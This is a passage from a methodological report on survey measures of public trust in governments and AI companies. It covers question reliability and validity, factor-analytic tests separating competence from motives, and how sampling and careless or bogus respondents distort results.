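The results for governments agreed well with the two polls from 2021 and less well with the two older surveys. (The ESS also asked a different question, which was how satisfied people were with the way their government was doing its job.) The 2023 round showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.82 with the Gallup World Poll of the same year and 0.53 with values surveys from 2017 to 2022. (OECD (2024) reports the squares of these correlations, 0.68 and 0.28.)

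The OECD also compared people's ratings of their national government in its 2021 and 2023 rounds. Across the 18 countries with ratings in both, the squared correlation was 0.35, which means a correlation of 0.59. This estimate is rough because there are so few countries, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.83.

The 0.59 more likely reflects real changes in trust in governments between the two surveys than an unreliable question. The OECD's results matched Gallup's at 0.82 in both years, even though the OECD had replaced YouGov with Ipsos as its main survey company in between. A question that produced erratic national figures would not match another organisation's poll so well twice.

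Two surveys can be highly correlated and still find different amounts of trust. Suppose that in one survey 30%, 40% and 50% of people in three countries say they trust their government, and in another 50%, 60% and 70% do. The correlation is 1, but the results differ by 20 points in every country. A high correlation therefore supports the claim that people in one country trust their government more than people in another do, but not that most people in a country trust their government.

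National figures also don't show the noise in individual answers, because it largely averages out over 2,000 respondents. To measure it, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice. MIDE UC's *Confianza en instituciones* (2022), a Chilean guide to American-style confidence questions, reports that a 1981 study by Smith found a correlation of 0.81 between the first and second answers. If nobody's confidence changed in between, about four-fifths of the variation in answers reflected lasting differences between people and one-fifth was noise. That is a good result for an attitude question, but it is more than forty years old, and some people may have repeated their first answer because they remembered it.

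The Chilean guide also reports how well the items agree with each other. In a 2016 survey, a scale of three items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84. Alpha is a common measure of reliability, and it depends on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha of 0.84 for three items implies an average correlation of about 0.64 between them. The 2018 survey had only two items, which correlated about as strongly, at 0.62, but two items with that correlation give an alpha of only 0.77. Adding a third item of similar quality made the score more reliable, and anyone writing questions about AI companies could easily do the same.

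### Whether people understand the question

González and Smith judged face validity by how many people left a question unanswered. The main instruments do well by this test. In the OECD's 2021 survey, about 2% to 4% of respondents answered "don't know" when rating most institutions, and 7% when rating international organisations, which are less familiar. The share for trust in government was 3% in the ESS, 2.6% in the Gallup World Poll and 2.1% in the WVS.

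However, people can answer a question without having the opinion it asks for. In 2023, the OECD asked separately about trust in the national and regional civil service. Most respondents gave very similar answers to both questions, and the OECD concluded that they did not distinguish between the two services. It decided to return to a single question in the next round.

Interviewing people about the questions can reveal such problems earlier. Before the 2023 round, researchers in Australia, Britain and Chile asked people how they understood new or revised questions, including what they thought "large-scale emergency" meant. The OECD simplified several questions as a result.

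González and Smith also tested construct validity by checking whether countries' trust levels varied with their social and economic conditions as theory predicts. The OECD later ran similar checks on individual answers. For example, trust in the courts correlated most strongly with the belief that courts make decisions free from political influence, as it should if the question measures trust in courts.

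### Telling one institution from another

Researchers use factor analysis to test whether respondents who rate the police, the courts and the government are expressing a single feeling about authority. The method looks for a few latent variables, called factors, that could explain the pattern of answers. King's College London notes that five factors account for 65% of the variation in answers about the WVS's list of 18 institutions. Brezzi and González, in *Government Analytics Using Citizen Surveys*, report a simpler result from the 2017 accuracy study. Answers there fell into three groups: political and administrative institutions, law and order, and non-governmental institutions such as the media.

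In *Does Quality of Governance Increase Trust in Politics and Institutions?*, Allegrezza, Langer and Joxhe (2025) tested the OECD's trust questions on 22,554 people in 18 countries. They separated trust in politics (national and local government, parliament and parties) from trust in institutions (police, civil service and courts). Their model fitted the answers well, but the two kinds of trust still correlated at 0.76 after the model removed the noise in individual questions. The two therefore shared 58% of their variation (0.76 squared).

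Trust in the police and trust in politicians each had a correlation of 0.78 with people's opinion of how well they are governed, slightly stronger than their correlation with each other. Allegrezza and colleagues measured that opinion using questions on matters such as bribery, fair treatment and satisfaction with public services. The OECD's questions therefore distinguish the two kinds of trust only moderately well, and are no better at distinguishing trust from the reasons for it. If the same holds for AI companies, a large part of any rating will reflect a general opinion of business or technology.

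### Whether answers predict behaviour

Trust questions have the least evidence for criterion validity, which is how well answers predict behaviour. In the experiment by Glaeser and colleagues, answers were weakly linked to whether respondents trusted others, but they were also related to how trustworthy the respondents themselves were. A question can therefore predict some behaviour without predicting the behaviour it is meant to measure.

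Questions about trust in institutions have had some success when tested against behaviour. Brezzi and González cite a study by Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) that compared European regions during the COVID-19 pandemic, using ESS answers on political trust from before the crisis and separately recorded data on people's movements. When governments announced lockdowns, people in high-trust regions cut their non-essential trips more than people in low-trust regions did. But the study compared regions rather than individuals, and high-trust regions may differ from others in ways that also affect travel.

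The OECD's 2017 guidelines found that questions about trust in institutions did well on construct validity, but that the evidence on face and convergent validity was unclear. They therefore advised statistical offices to treat these questions as experimental, although they considered questions about trust in other people ready for official use. The OECD expected to publish new guidelines during 2024, but its website still listed them as forthcoming in September 2026, so the 2017 advice still applies. The OECD's description of the new edition indicates that trust questions will move from experimental status towards formal standards.

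### The institution or the people in charge

A question about trust in "the government" could measure trust in a lasting institution or approval of the politicians who currently run it. The political scientists Arthur Miller and Jack Citrin argued about this in 1974, after trust on the ANES questions had fallen steeply. Miller thought that Americans had become dissatisfied with both parties' policies, and that this discontent could threaten support for the political system itself. Citrin answered that the questions mostly recorded disapproval of the politicians in office and a fashionable cynicism that people did not take very seriously. He pointed out that many people who gave cynical answers were also proud of the American form of government. Miller replied that the discontent was real.

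Several later findings support Citrin's reading of the question, though not his view of how serious the discontent was. Brezzi and González write that measures of trust in government are largely "proxies of political trust or trust in the current government". In 2021, Mexico's statistical office asked about the president instead of the government, and the results matched national opinion polls about him. The OECD left Mexico's results out of its comparison because respondents might have confused the person with the institution. New Zealand did not ask about trust in the national government, because of its rules on the political neutrality of public agencies.

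The correlations with the older WVS support the same conclusion. They were 0.77 for parliament and for the courts, but only 0.63 for the government and 0.64 for political parties. If people judge a government by who is in power, an old survey should match a new one less well for governments than for courts, as it did here. However, these differences are based on few countries.

By contrast, *Do elections influence trust?* (González and Kyander, 2025) found no significant effect of elections on trust in institutions. It used CRONOS-2, an online panel study linked to the ESS, which questioned people in nine European countries twice within a short period. The researchers compared changes in trust in countries that held elections between the two rounds with changes in countries that did not.

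This evidence against Citrin is weaker than it appears, because an election may leave the same party in power. Even when power changes hands, opposite changes in trust can cancel out in the average. Suppose supporters of the winning party raise their trust from 4 to 6, and an equal number of supporters of the losing party lower theirs from 6 to 4. The average stays at 5, although everyone's answer depended on who was in power. To rule this out, researchers need separate results for the two groups of voters. With only nine countries, they could also miss a modest effect.

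People's answers about trust depend on whom or what the question names. Fitzgerald (2024) reports that in almost every country in a recent round of the ESS, people trusted parliament more than political parties, and parties more than politicians. Surveys that name an institution should therefore get different results from surveys that name its leaders.

### Low trust and active distrust

The OECD counts everyone who answers from 0 to 4 as having "low or no trust", which groups sceptical people with actively distrustful ones. Its own guidelines advise against arbitrary labels such as "high" and "low" for groups of answers. The 43% in its latest results is therefore not a measure of how many people actively distrust their government.

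Timothy Cook and Paul Gronke examined this problem in *The Skeptical American* (2005), using American survey questions that let people express active distrust. They concluded that most people with low trust were sceptical rather than cynical. These people would not give the government the benefit of the doubt, but they did not assume it would behave badly either. This helps Citrin's case, because people can be sceptical of leaders and still support the system.

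Their conclusion may not apply to AI companies, since 70% of the voters in Demand Progress's poll chose "distrust". The poll's demanding wording may explain part of that result. A pollster could ask everyone who gives a low rating a follow-up question about whether they expect the company to act against the public's interests or don't know enough to rely on it. This would leave the original question unchanged, so answers to it would remain comparable with those from other surveys.

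### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies are not elected, so trust in them should not rise and fall with elections as trust in a government may. But many AI companies have famous chief executives, who could affect the answers much as Mexico's president did. A GSS-style question about "the people running" OpenAI may mainly measure opinions of Sam Altman. Researchers can check this by asking a random half of the sample about the company and the other half about its leaders.

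Lack of familiarity is a bigger obstacle, because far more people have no opinion of Anthropic than of most public institutions. If a survey does not offer "don't know", many of them will probably rate Anthropic like any other technology company, much as the OECD's respondents rated the regional civil service the same as the national one. Researchers can test for this by including "large companies" and "technology companies" in the same list, in random order. If ratings of Anthropic match the ratings of the other two, the item has no discriminant validity.

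People also have less direct experience of AI companies than of public services. The OECD found that people who had used a public service were more satisfied with it than people who had not. Users of AI products may judge the companies differently from people who know them only from the news. A survey should therefore record which AI products each respondent has used.

#### Adding AI to a General Social Survey question

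In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) adapted the GSS question to test how mentioning AI changes the answers. They asked some respondents how much they trusted those in charge of American companies "to do what is best for society", on a scale from 1 to 7. Others, chosen at random, were asked the same question about companies that use a particular tool. The full experiment ran from July 2020 to April 2021, also covered police precincts, hospitals and government agencies, and collected 18,758 answers.

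| Companies in the question | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| American companies | 3.76 |
| Those that use mindfulness training | 3.90 |
| Those that use smartphone apps | 3.53 |
| Those that use machine learning algorithms | 3.47 |
| Those that use AI systems | 3.34 |
| Those that use implicit bias training | 3.29 |

Every tool except mindfulness training lowered trust significantly. Mentioning AI lowered it by 0.42 points for companies, 0.36 for hospitals and 0.80 for police precincts, but raised it slightly for government agencies, which had the lowest trust to begin with.

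These results are encouraging for the question because a few extra words changed the answers, so respondents were reading them and not just reporting a general feeling about business. But only part of the drop seems to be about AI. Mentioning smartphone apps lowered trust in companies by 0.23 points, 0.19 less than mentioning AI did. Collins and Jones compared each tool only with the plain question, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the difference between apps and AI.

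The companies in this experiment were also users of AI rather than developers. Collins and Jones asked about research labs that develop AI systems, which are more like AI companies, but they left the labs out of their published comparison. All the answers were collected before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

#### Distrust of companies and attitudes to AI

A dislike of big business could also shape what people think of AI. Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway tested this while validating their General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which measures positive and negative attitudes separately. People who distrusted corporations more had more negative attitudes to AI overall, and people who trusted others more saw more benefits in it.

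Schepman and Rodway's findings support including a question about large companies in any survey on trust in AI companies. If trust in AI companies and trust in large companies both fall by 5 points in a year, news about AI may have had little to do with the decline. However, Schepman and Rodway measured attitudes to the technology, not trust in the firms that make it. Their data also cannot establish whether distrust of corporations came before negative attitudes to AI. Someone who is afraid of AI may come to distrust the corporations that sell it.

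#### Predicting support for limits on AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* comes closest to testing the criterion validity of questions about trust in AI companies. It uses the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which was nationally representative of the United States. Based on studies of other industries, the paper predicted that people who trust the AI industry would be less willing to support slowing AI development or banning some AI systems. In one of those studies, people who trusted fuel companies were less supportive of rules on petrol supply.

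As predicted, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions, and people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support them. A measure that recorded only noise would not have produced this pattern. The opposite directions also suggest that the answers did not just reflect a general tendency to trust, which would have made both relationships run in the same direction.

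Support for a ban is an opinion, and a stronger test would record something people do. Respondents also gave that opinion in the same survey as their trust ratings, and the OECD warns in its guidelines that answers can be related partly because researchers collected them by the same method. A third factor could contribute too. For instance, people who welcome new technology might both trust its makers and oppose limits on it. The finding may not extend to milder policies, since heavy users of AI in Anthropic's survey had higher trust but a typical level of support for government involvement.

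### A verdict on each question

Each question in the table is judged as a measure of trust in AI companies. Evidence about governments is a good reason to choose one question over another, but it does not prove that the question works for AI companies. Researchers should ask some of the same people their chosen question again after a week or two, and check that ratings of AI companies differ from ratings of large companies in general.

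| Question | Verdict | Reason and changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 0 to 10 | Usable as it stands | It matches other surveys from the same year well and offers "don't know". Researchers need only add AI companies to the list. |
| ESS, 0 to 10 | Usable after adaptation | It is almost the same as the OECD question, but researchers should show "don't know" as an answer. |
| WVS, four degrees of confidence | Usable after adaptation | It also needs a visible "don't know". It is most useful for comparison with existing WVS results. |
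| Gallup World Poll, yes or no | Usable after adaptation | It ranks countries much as the OECD question does but cannot separate mild doubt from hostility. A second question on strength of feeling would fix this. |
| GSS, the people running an institution | Usable after adaptation | It measures trust in leaders. Researchers who want to measure trust in a company should name the company instead. |
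| ANES, trust in the government in Washington | Unsuitable | The set concerns one government, and items on wasted taxes have no equivalent for a company. |
| AIMS, trust in AI companies | Usable after adaptation | It predicts support for restrictions, but researchers should count "not sure" separately and not as moderate trust. |

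## Asking about competence and asking about motives

A single trust question, however reliable, does not show why people distrust a company. Someone who thinks OpenAI is brilliant and greedy may give it the same low rating as someone who thinks it means well but cannot control its software. Better engineering could reassure people who doubt OpenAI's skill but alarm those who doubt its intentions.

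An experiment in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that a general trust score does not separate competence from motives. The researchers gave 270 Americans a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Another 270 people read about systems with high or low integrity, with a flight-booking app in place of the medical one. High integrity meant that the system operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Everyone completed the Trust in Automation Scale, a widely used 12-item questionnaire. Good performance raised scores by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and high integrity raised them by 1.5 to 2.5. Both effects are very large, so someone who saw only that a score had risen could not tell which quality had improved.

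Asking about the qualities separately doesn't help if researchers then publish only the average. Suppose people rate two companies from 0 to 10:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 9 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 2 | 6 |
| Integrity | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

People think company A is skilled but selfish and company B is decent but inept, yet the two companies have the same average rating. A 3-point rise in A's integrity rating or B's competence rating would raise that company's average to 6.

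The index of trust in AI companies in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* has this problem because it averages its three items. A respondent who gives a general trust rating of 4 and says companies do not put safety over profits (scored 1) but can control their AI (scored 7) gets an index of 4, as does a respondent with the same general trust rating and the opposite opinions on safety and control.

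### Writing items that separate ability from intentions

A competence item and a motive item should concern the same task. If researchers ask whether OpenAI builds good models and whether it cares about privacy, a gap between the answers could reflect the two tasks and not the two qualities. The nine items below keep the tasks constant:

| | Users' data | Misuse by criminals | Faults in its AI |
|---|---|---|---|
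| Competence | How able is OpenAI to keep its users' data secure? | How able is OpenAI to stop criminals from misusing its AI? | How able is OpenAI to find and fix faults in its AI? |
| Benevolence | How much does OpenAI care about its users' privacy? | How much does OpenAI care about the victims of such misuse? | How much does OpenAI care about people harmed by such faults? |
| Integrity | How honest is OpenAI about what it does with users' data? | How honest is OpenAI about how criminals misuse its AI? | How honest is OpenAI about faults in its AI? |

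Respondents could answer from 0 to 10 or choose "don't know". The items are questions to avoid acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Using three tasks lets researchers check whether answers group by quality (such as integrity) or by task (such as protecting data). If people's three answers about data are more alike than their three answers about honesty, the survey has measured opinions about data protection more than opinions about integrity.

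A general item, such as "How much do you trust OpenAI?", leaves respondents to choose both the task and the grounds for their answer. "How much do you trust OpenAI to keep its users' data secure?" specifies the task, but a low answer could still mean that the respondent thinks OpenAI lacks the skill, doesn't care or lies. Surveys should still include such an item, because it measures trust itself, while the nine items measure reasons for it. It should come first, so that the detailed questions cannot influence the answer.

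Respondents may not distinguish competence from motives even when a survey asks about them separately. *From tools to thieves* measures integrity by the belief that AI will be "safe and secure to use", but a respondent could easily take that as a question about engineering.

### How factor analysis tests whether the parts are distinct

Factor analysis, which the previous section introduced, treats each answer as a sum:

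answer = loading × factor + everything else

The loading measures how closely an item follows the factor. If researchers put all answers on a common scale, and each item belongs to one factor, the square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. For example, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a loading of 0.787 on competence for "The AI is reliable", so the competence factor explains 62% of the variation in answers to that item. For an item on how quickly AI works, the loading is 0.568 and the share is 32%.

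Researchers usually begin with an exploratory analysis, in which the answers determine how the items group. They then state a grouping in advance and test it on different people with a confirmatory analysis. The grouping fits well if it can reproduce the actual correlations between items. Three statistics are common, shown here with the limits that Sun and colleagues used:

| Statistic | What it measures | Acceptable value |
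|---|---|---|
| CFI | How much better the model fits than one in which all items are unrelated | 0.90 or higher |
| RMSEA | Misfit, adjusted for the complexity of the model | 0.07 or lower |
| SRMR | The typical gap between actual and predicted correlations | 0.08 or lower |

A good fit is not enough to show that two factors are distinct. A model with separate factors for benevolence and integrity may fit well even if the two are almost perfectly correlated. Many researchers therefore apply a further test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, which compares two quantities:

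average variance extracted (AVE) = the average of a factor's squared loadings

shared variance = the square of the correlation between two factors

Each factor's average variance extracted (AVE) should be larger than the variance that factor shares with the other factor. Otherwise, it has more in common with the other factor than with its own items.

### An experiment with an American and a Chinese label

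In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst told 403 American adults about a new AI model from either an American or a Chinese company (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Participants rated the model on eleven trust items and then debated it for three rounds. The model was actually OpenAI's GPT-4o in both groups.

The items covered competence, benevolence and integrity. Liu and colleagues compared a model with three factors to one that merged benevolence and integrity into a single factor. Fit did not favour either: CFI was 0.957 with three factors and 0.955 with two, and RMSEA was too high in both cases, at 0.107 and 0.106. But benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, and they failed the Fornell–Larcker test clearly:

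| | Variance explained in its own items (AVE) | Variance shared with the other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.814² = 66% | 0.966² = 93% |
| Integrity | 0.899² = 81% | 0.966² = 93% |

Liu and colleagues therefore merged the two into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust". Choung and colleagues, who devised the items in 2023, had found the same grouping. Liu and colleagues also noticed that two benevolence items had nearly the same meaning. One was about whether the AI cared about people's well-being, and the other was about whether it was concerned about their problems. Once they allowed for this overlap, CFI rose to 0.978 and RMSEA fell to 0.076. They made that change after seeing the data, so the improvement would have to be confirmed in another sample.

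The study compared three factors with two, but did not test whether a single factor would be enough. The main evidence that competence is separate comes from the experiment, in which people who read that the model was Chinese gave it lower human-like trust, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the same functionality trust.

Ratings of benevolence and honesty may not merge for well-known companies. Participants had read only a short description of an unfamiliar product, which gave them little basis for telling the two apart. If a well-known company openly put profit before its users, people who followed the news could rate it as honest but not benevolent.

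### What the scales for AI systems found

Sun and colleagues developed their scale with adults in China and the United States. They began with 72 items, used answers from 1,546 people to reduce them to 22, and tested the shorter scale on 1,426 others. They found four factors: competence, benevolence combined with integrity, perceived risk, and affective trust, which includes items such as "AI is my close friend".

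Competence correlated with benevolence and integrity at 0.66, so the two shared 44% of their variance. The published loadings give an AVE of 52% for competence and 46% for benevolence and integrity, which means that the factors pass the Fornell–Larcker test, though only just. (The paper gives higher AVEs of 63% and 59%, but these do not match its loadings.)

Items on whether AI is deceptive or underhanded belonged to the perceived-risk factor, although one might expect them to measure integrity. This may be partly because all five items in that factor are worded negatively. The Trust in Automation Scale also tends to split into a trust factor and a distrust factor. Anyone writing items about AI companies should therefore avoid wording the competence items positively and the integrity items negatively, because the wording alone could produce two factors.

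Lai and colleagues started with 14 items for their Chinese scale, including three on benevolence and two on integrity. In an exploratory analysis of 455 people's answers, both integrity items and two of the benevolence items grouped with competence, and they dropped all four. They tested the remaining ten items on 479 other people. A three-factor model fitted far better than a one-factor model, with a CFI of 0.967 against 0.767. However, the instrumental factor, which covers capability and stable performance, failed the Fornell–Larcker test of whether it was distinct from the transparency factor. The two factors passed a more lenient test, which compares correlations between items from different factors with correlations between items from the same factor.

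The transparency items are also doubtful measures of trust. Each is a statement that the respondent would trust AI more if it did something, such as providing its sources. A person who does not trust AI at all could agree strongly with all three and so receive a higher trust score. Among people with similar scores on the other two factors, those who agreed more with the transparency items used AI less often.

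| Scale | Factors | CFI | RMSEA | Where honesty belonged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | 0.978 | 0.076 | With benevolence |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 | 0.956 | 0.055 | Items on deception joined perceived risk |
| Lai and colleagues | 3 | 0.967 | 0.071 | With competence, before the researchers dropped it |

Honesty also grouped with competence in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024), where people rated AI on pairs of opposite words. "Dishonest–honest" loaded at 0.69 on the same factor as "incompetent–competent", while "apathetic–empathetic" belonged to another factor. This grouping makes more sense for software than for companies. A chatbot that states falsehoods is both inaccurate and, in a loose sense, dishonest, but a company can build an accurate chatbot and lie about how it did so.

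### Whether a validated scale for AI companies exists

All of these scales are about AI systems, as is the 16-item scale for non-experts' trust in medical AI that Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) present in *Human and AI Trust*. The index in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* covers companies, but it has only three items and combines motives with competence. There appears to be no validated scale for public trust in AI companies.

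Replacing "AI" with "OpenAI" in an existing scale would not create a scale of trust in AI companies. Some items would become absurd, such as the one on friendship, and answers to the others could group differently. People also do not always separate their trust in AI from their trust in the companies that make it. One person whom Lai and colleagues interviewed distrusted generative AI because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission, which is a complaint about companies.

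A better starting point is a scale for government organisations by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies (2017), because it already asks about an organisation's competence, benevolence and integrity. Its items leave a space for the organisation's name. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* shows how researchers adapted some of them from a municipality to a federal government. The last column suggests a version for AI companies:

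| Municipality | Federal government | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| It is expert | It has enough expertise to lead the country | It has enough expertise to make its AI safe |
| It acts in the interest of citizens | It acts in citizens' best interest | It acts in the interest of the public |
| It does its best to help citizens who need help | The same | It does its best to help people whom its AI has harmed |

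Another item, on how well the municipality carries out its duty, is harder to adapt. A municipality has legal duties to its residents, but respondents could think a company's duty is to its shareholders, its customers or everyone. The word "citizens" causes a similar problem, because a company may treat its users well at other people's expense. Researchers would have to choose one group and test the new items from the beginning, because evidence from municipalities does not show how people think about AI companies.

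### Which traits raise trust in an AI company

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a direct test of how different qualities affect trust. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore graded descriptions of unnamed AI companies. Each description combined five traits with three possible levels each, giving 243 possible companies. Each person graded 40 descriptions, and the first 13 were practice, which left 16,200 grades.

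The table shows how much each trait raised a company's grade compared with that trait's lowest level. A company with the lowest level of every trait had an estimated grade of 2.87.

| Trait | Description, compared with the lowest level | Effect on grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains fully how its AI works, instead of not at all | +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Envisions benefits for society and listens to customers, instead of neither | +1.52 |
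| Standards | Follows international standards, instead of its own | +0.62 |
| Data | Trains on a large amount of public data, instead of a limited amount | +0.43 |
| Reliability | Its AI also handles a variety of complex environments, instead of only standard ones | +0.14 |

Data designed specially for the task had no significant effect, although the researchers considered it the best kind. They suggest that participants may not have recognised it as better. Transparency and benevolence also reinforced each other, and a company with the highest level of both gained about 0.4 points more than the two separate effects added together.

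In another part of the experiment, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more. The companies were average except that each had the highest level of a different trait. Only 24% chose the more reliable company over the more benevolent one, and 20% chose it over the more transparent one.

Prissé and colleagues conclude that people care about evidence of goodwill and assume that the technology will be good enough. Their experiment supports this only in part, because even the least reliable AI in it could do its job in standard environments. The experiment shows that extra versatility earns little trust, but it doesn't show how much trust a company would lose if its product often failed. In the experiment from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, where some systems performed badly, performance had a very large effect on trust.

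The conclusion also depends on how one classifies transparency, which had the strongest influence on trust. Prissé and colleagues count it as part of ability, following earlier research based on interviews with people in the industry. Many people would instead see a company's willingness to explain itself as a sign of honesty, which would mean that motives mattered most. A survey that asks about transparency but not why it matters cannot settle the question.

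The participants volunteered through Telegram groups and included many students, so they do not represent Singapore's population. They also judged companies from a few lines of text. People who already have opinions of OpenAI or Google may pay less attention to such descriptions.

### Whether the parts are only one overall liking

People may simply like or dislike a company and answer every question accordingly, rather than form separate opinions of its competence and motives. Psychologists call this a halo effect. If it explains the answers, nine items would measure the same thing as one, but more reliably.

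The best evidence for this objection comes from *The dimensionality of trust-relevant constructs in four institutional domains* (PytlikZillig, Hamm and colleagues, 2016), a study of American public institutions. In one of its surveys, 890 residents of Lincoln, Nebraska, rated their city government. A model with a separate factor for each quality fitted better than one that combined them all, with a CFI of 0.964 against 0.906. But care correlated at 0.92 with both competence and honesty. This means competence and care shared 85% of their variance, more than the 77% and 73% that each explained in its own survey items, according to the loadings. The two therefore fail the Fornell–Larcker test, suggesting that residents barely distinguished a capable city government from a caring one.

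Some research on AI also suggests an overlap. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models* presents an eight-item scale whose items all belong to one factor. However, the overlap varies in strength. When PytlikZillig and colleagues asked 399 Americans about their state governments, only three correlations between factors exceeded 0.8, whereas twelve had exceeded 0.9 in Lincoln.

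The objection stands even when average ratings differ. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) reports that people rated an AI assistant 4.81 on average for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. People may find it easier to credit software with honesty than with concern for their interests, and how much each person likes the assistant could still raise or lower both ratings together. The same applies to the finding, described earlier, that far more Americans believe businesses have the power to improve lives than trust their intentions.

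A better reply is that something can change one opinion without changing the other, as Liu and colleagues' Chinese label did. If participants had only an overall liking for the model, a label that made them like it less should also have lowered their ratings of its competence. A statistical test ruled out any effect on competence larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence is limited, because the effect on human-like trust was also about that size and the experiment involved one fictional product.

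Liu and colleagues also found that, among people who debated a political topic with the supposedly Chinese model, those with higher functionality trust moved further towards its position, and those with higher human-like trust moved less. Overall liking could not easily produce these opposite relationships. But the pattern appeared in only one of the four experimental groups, each with about 100 people, and the researchers call it tentative.

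The distinction between competence and motives therefore has better support than the one between benevolence and integrity. Researchers should publish separate scores for competence and motives, and divide motives further only if their own data justify it. They can also test for a halo effect by asking people how much they like the company. If competence and motives are distinct parts of trust, then among people who like a company equally, competence ratings should better predict whether they rely on its chatbot's answers, and motive ratings whether they want outside inspectors to check its work.

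## Who answers the survey and how carefully

Well-written questions can still produce a wrong figure. The people who take the survey may differ from the public, answer without reading, or read carefully but know almost nothing about the company they are rating.

### How recruitment changes the answers

GESIS, a German social science research institute, recruited one panel in two ways. By 2023, 800 members had come from a national survey with a probability sample, and 1,768 had clicked on an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) reports that regular use of ChatGPT was twice as common among the people recruited through advertisements as among those from the survey. Both groups answered the same questions, so wording cannot explain the difference.

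GESIS summarised such differences by dividing the gap between the groups by the share in the probability sample, then averaging over all the answers. If 5% of the probability sample and 10% of the other group use ChatGPT regularly, the relative difference is 100%, even though the gap is only 5 percentage points. The average was 37% for use of ChatGPT but only 15% for agreement with four statements about AI, including one that companies can easily misuse it. The recruitment method therefore affected reported use of ChatGPT more than reported opinions about AI.

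People recruited on social media use more AI, but they do not necessarily like it more. GESIS points out that they may also know more about AI, which could make them more sceptical. In Anthropic's survey, however, heavy AI users trusted AI companies more than the public did, so a sample with too many of them would probably overstate trust.

Opt-in panels also differ from one another. EMI, a firm that supplies survey samples, found that 55% of people from one panel used ChatGPT, compared with 26% from another. Differences in age or education between the panels may explain part of the gap. EMI recommends blending several panels, though it has a commercial interest in that advice.

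Pew Research Center (2023) checked the accuracy of three probability panels and three opt-in samples against government statistics on 28 subjects, including voting, health and work. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the probability panels. Nobody can run the same check on trust in AI companies, because no official figure exists.

Even with probability sampling, most people invited to take part decline. Pew Research Center gives a cumulative response rate of 3% for its February 2026 survey on AI, which accounts for people who refused to join its panel or later left. People who are wary of technology may be among those who refuse. Pew interviewed 189 of its 5,119 respondents by telephone, which helps include people who avoid the internet but does not reach people who refuse surveys.

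Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a probability-based sample is no longer a useful sign of a survey's accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both probability and opt-in surveys. Pew Research Center has invested heavily in probability panels, yet its *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* concedes that opt-in polls can match probability polls on questions put to all adults, such as approval of the president, and that bad weighting has ruined some probability polls. But opt-in polls do worse on young adults and on rare opinions and behaviour.

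### What weighting by age and education cannot repair

Weighting makes up for a shortage of older respondents by counting each of them more than once, but it cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as how often people use AI.

Suppose that 20% of the public use AI every day. Of these daily users, 30% trust AI companies, compared with 10% of everyone else. Now suppose that an opt-in panel matches the public in age and education, but has twice as many daily users in every age group and at every level of education:

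| | Public | Opt-in panel |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of AI | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 60% |
| Trust in AI companies | 14% | 18% |

Weighting by age and education would leave the 18% unchanged, because the panel already has the right mix of both. Weighting by daily use would lower it to 14%, if the pollster knew the true share of daily users from a good probability sample. The weighted figure would still be wrong if the daily users on the panel liked AI companies more than other daily users do.

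*Hybrid Panels* (2026) offers some evidence that attitudes to AI can affect who takes part without affecting the sample's mix of education. The researchers asked people whether they would join a panel that combined humans and AI. Those who said they probably would scored 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, compared with 3.13 for those who said they probably would not. The groups did not differ significantly in education, so weighting by education could not remove this difference. The willing group contained more men and was further to the right politically.

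A survey invitation that mentions AI might strongly attract people who like AI. An ordinary invitation should not attract them as strongly, so pollsters would do better to describe the subject as technology or current affairs.

### Careless and false answers

Some careless respondents pick options at random. Others choose the same option all the way down a list, which researchers call straight-lining, or agree with statements regardless of their content. Random answers weaken the correlations between items, so a scale looks less reliable than it is. Straight-lining strengthens them, because a person who gives OpenAI a 7 for competence without reading also gives it a 7 for honesty. It can therefore look just like the halo effect described in the previous section.

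Most careless respondents are still members of the public with opinions of their own, whereas bogus respondents take surveys only for the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully. They may also lie about their age or ethnicity to qualify. Opt-in panels attract them because anyone can join. Pew estimates that someone using AI to run five false accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys but only about $22 a month from Pew's own panel, whose members cannot enrol themselves and take fewer than two surveys a month on average.

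Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes how large the resulting errors can be. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its probability panel the same question a month later. If bogus respondents always agreed, they could produce that gap by making up about 18% of the opt-in poll's respondents under 30. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

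### How carelessness can look like a rise in trust

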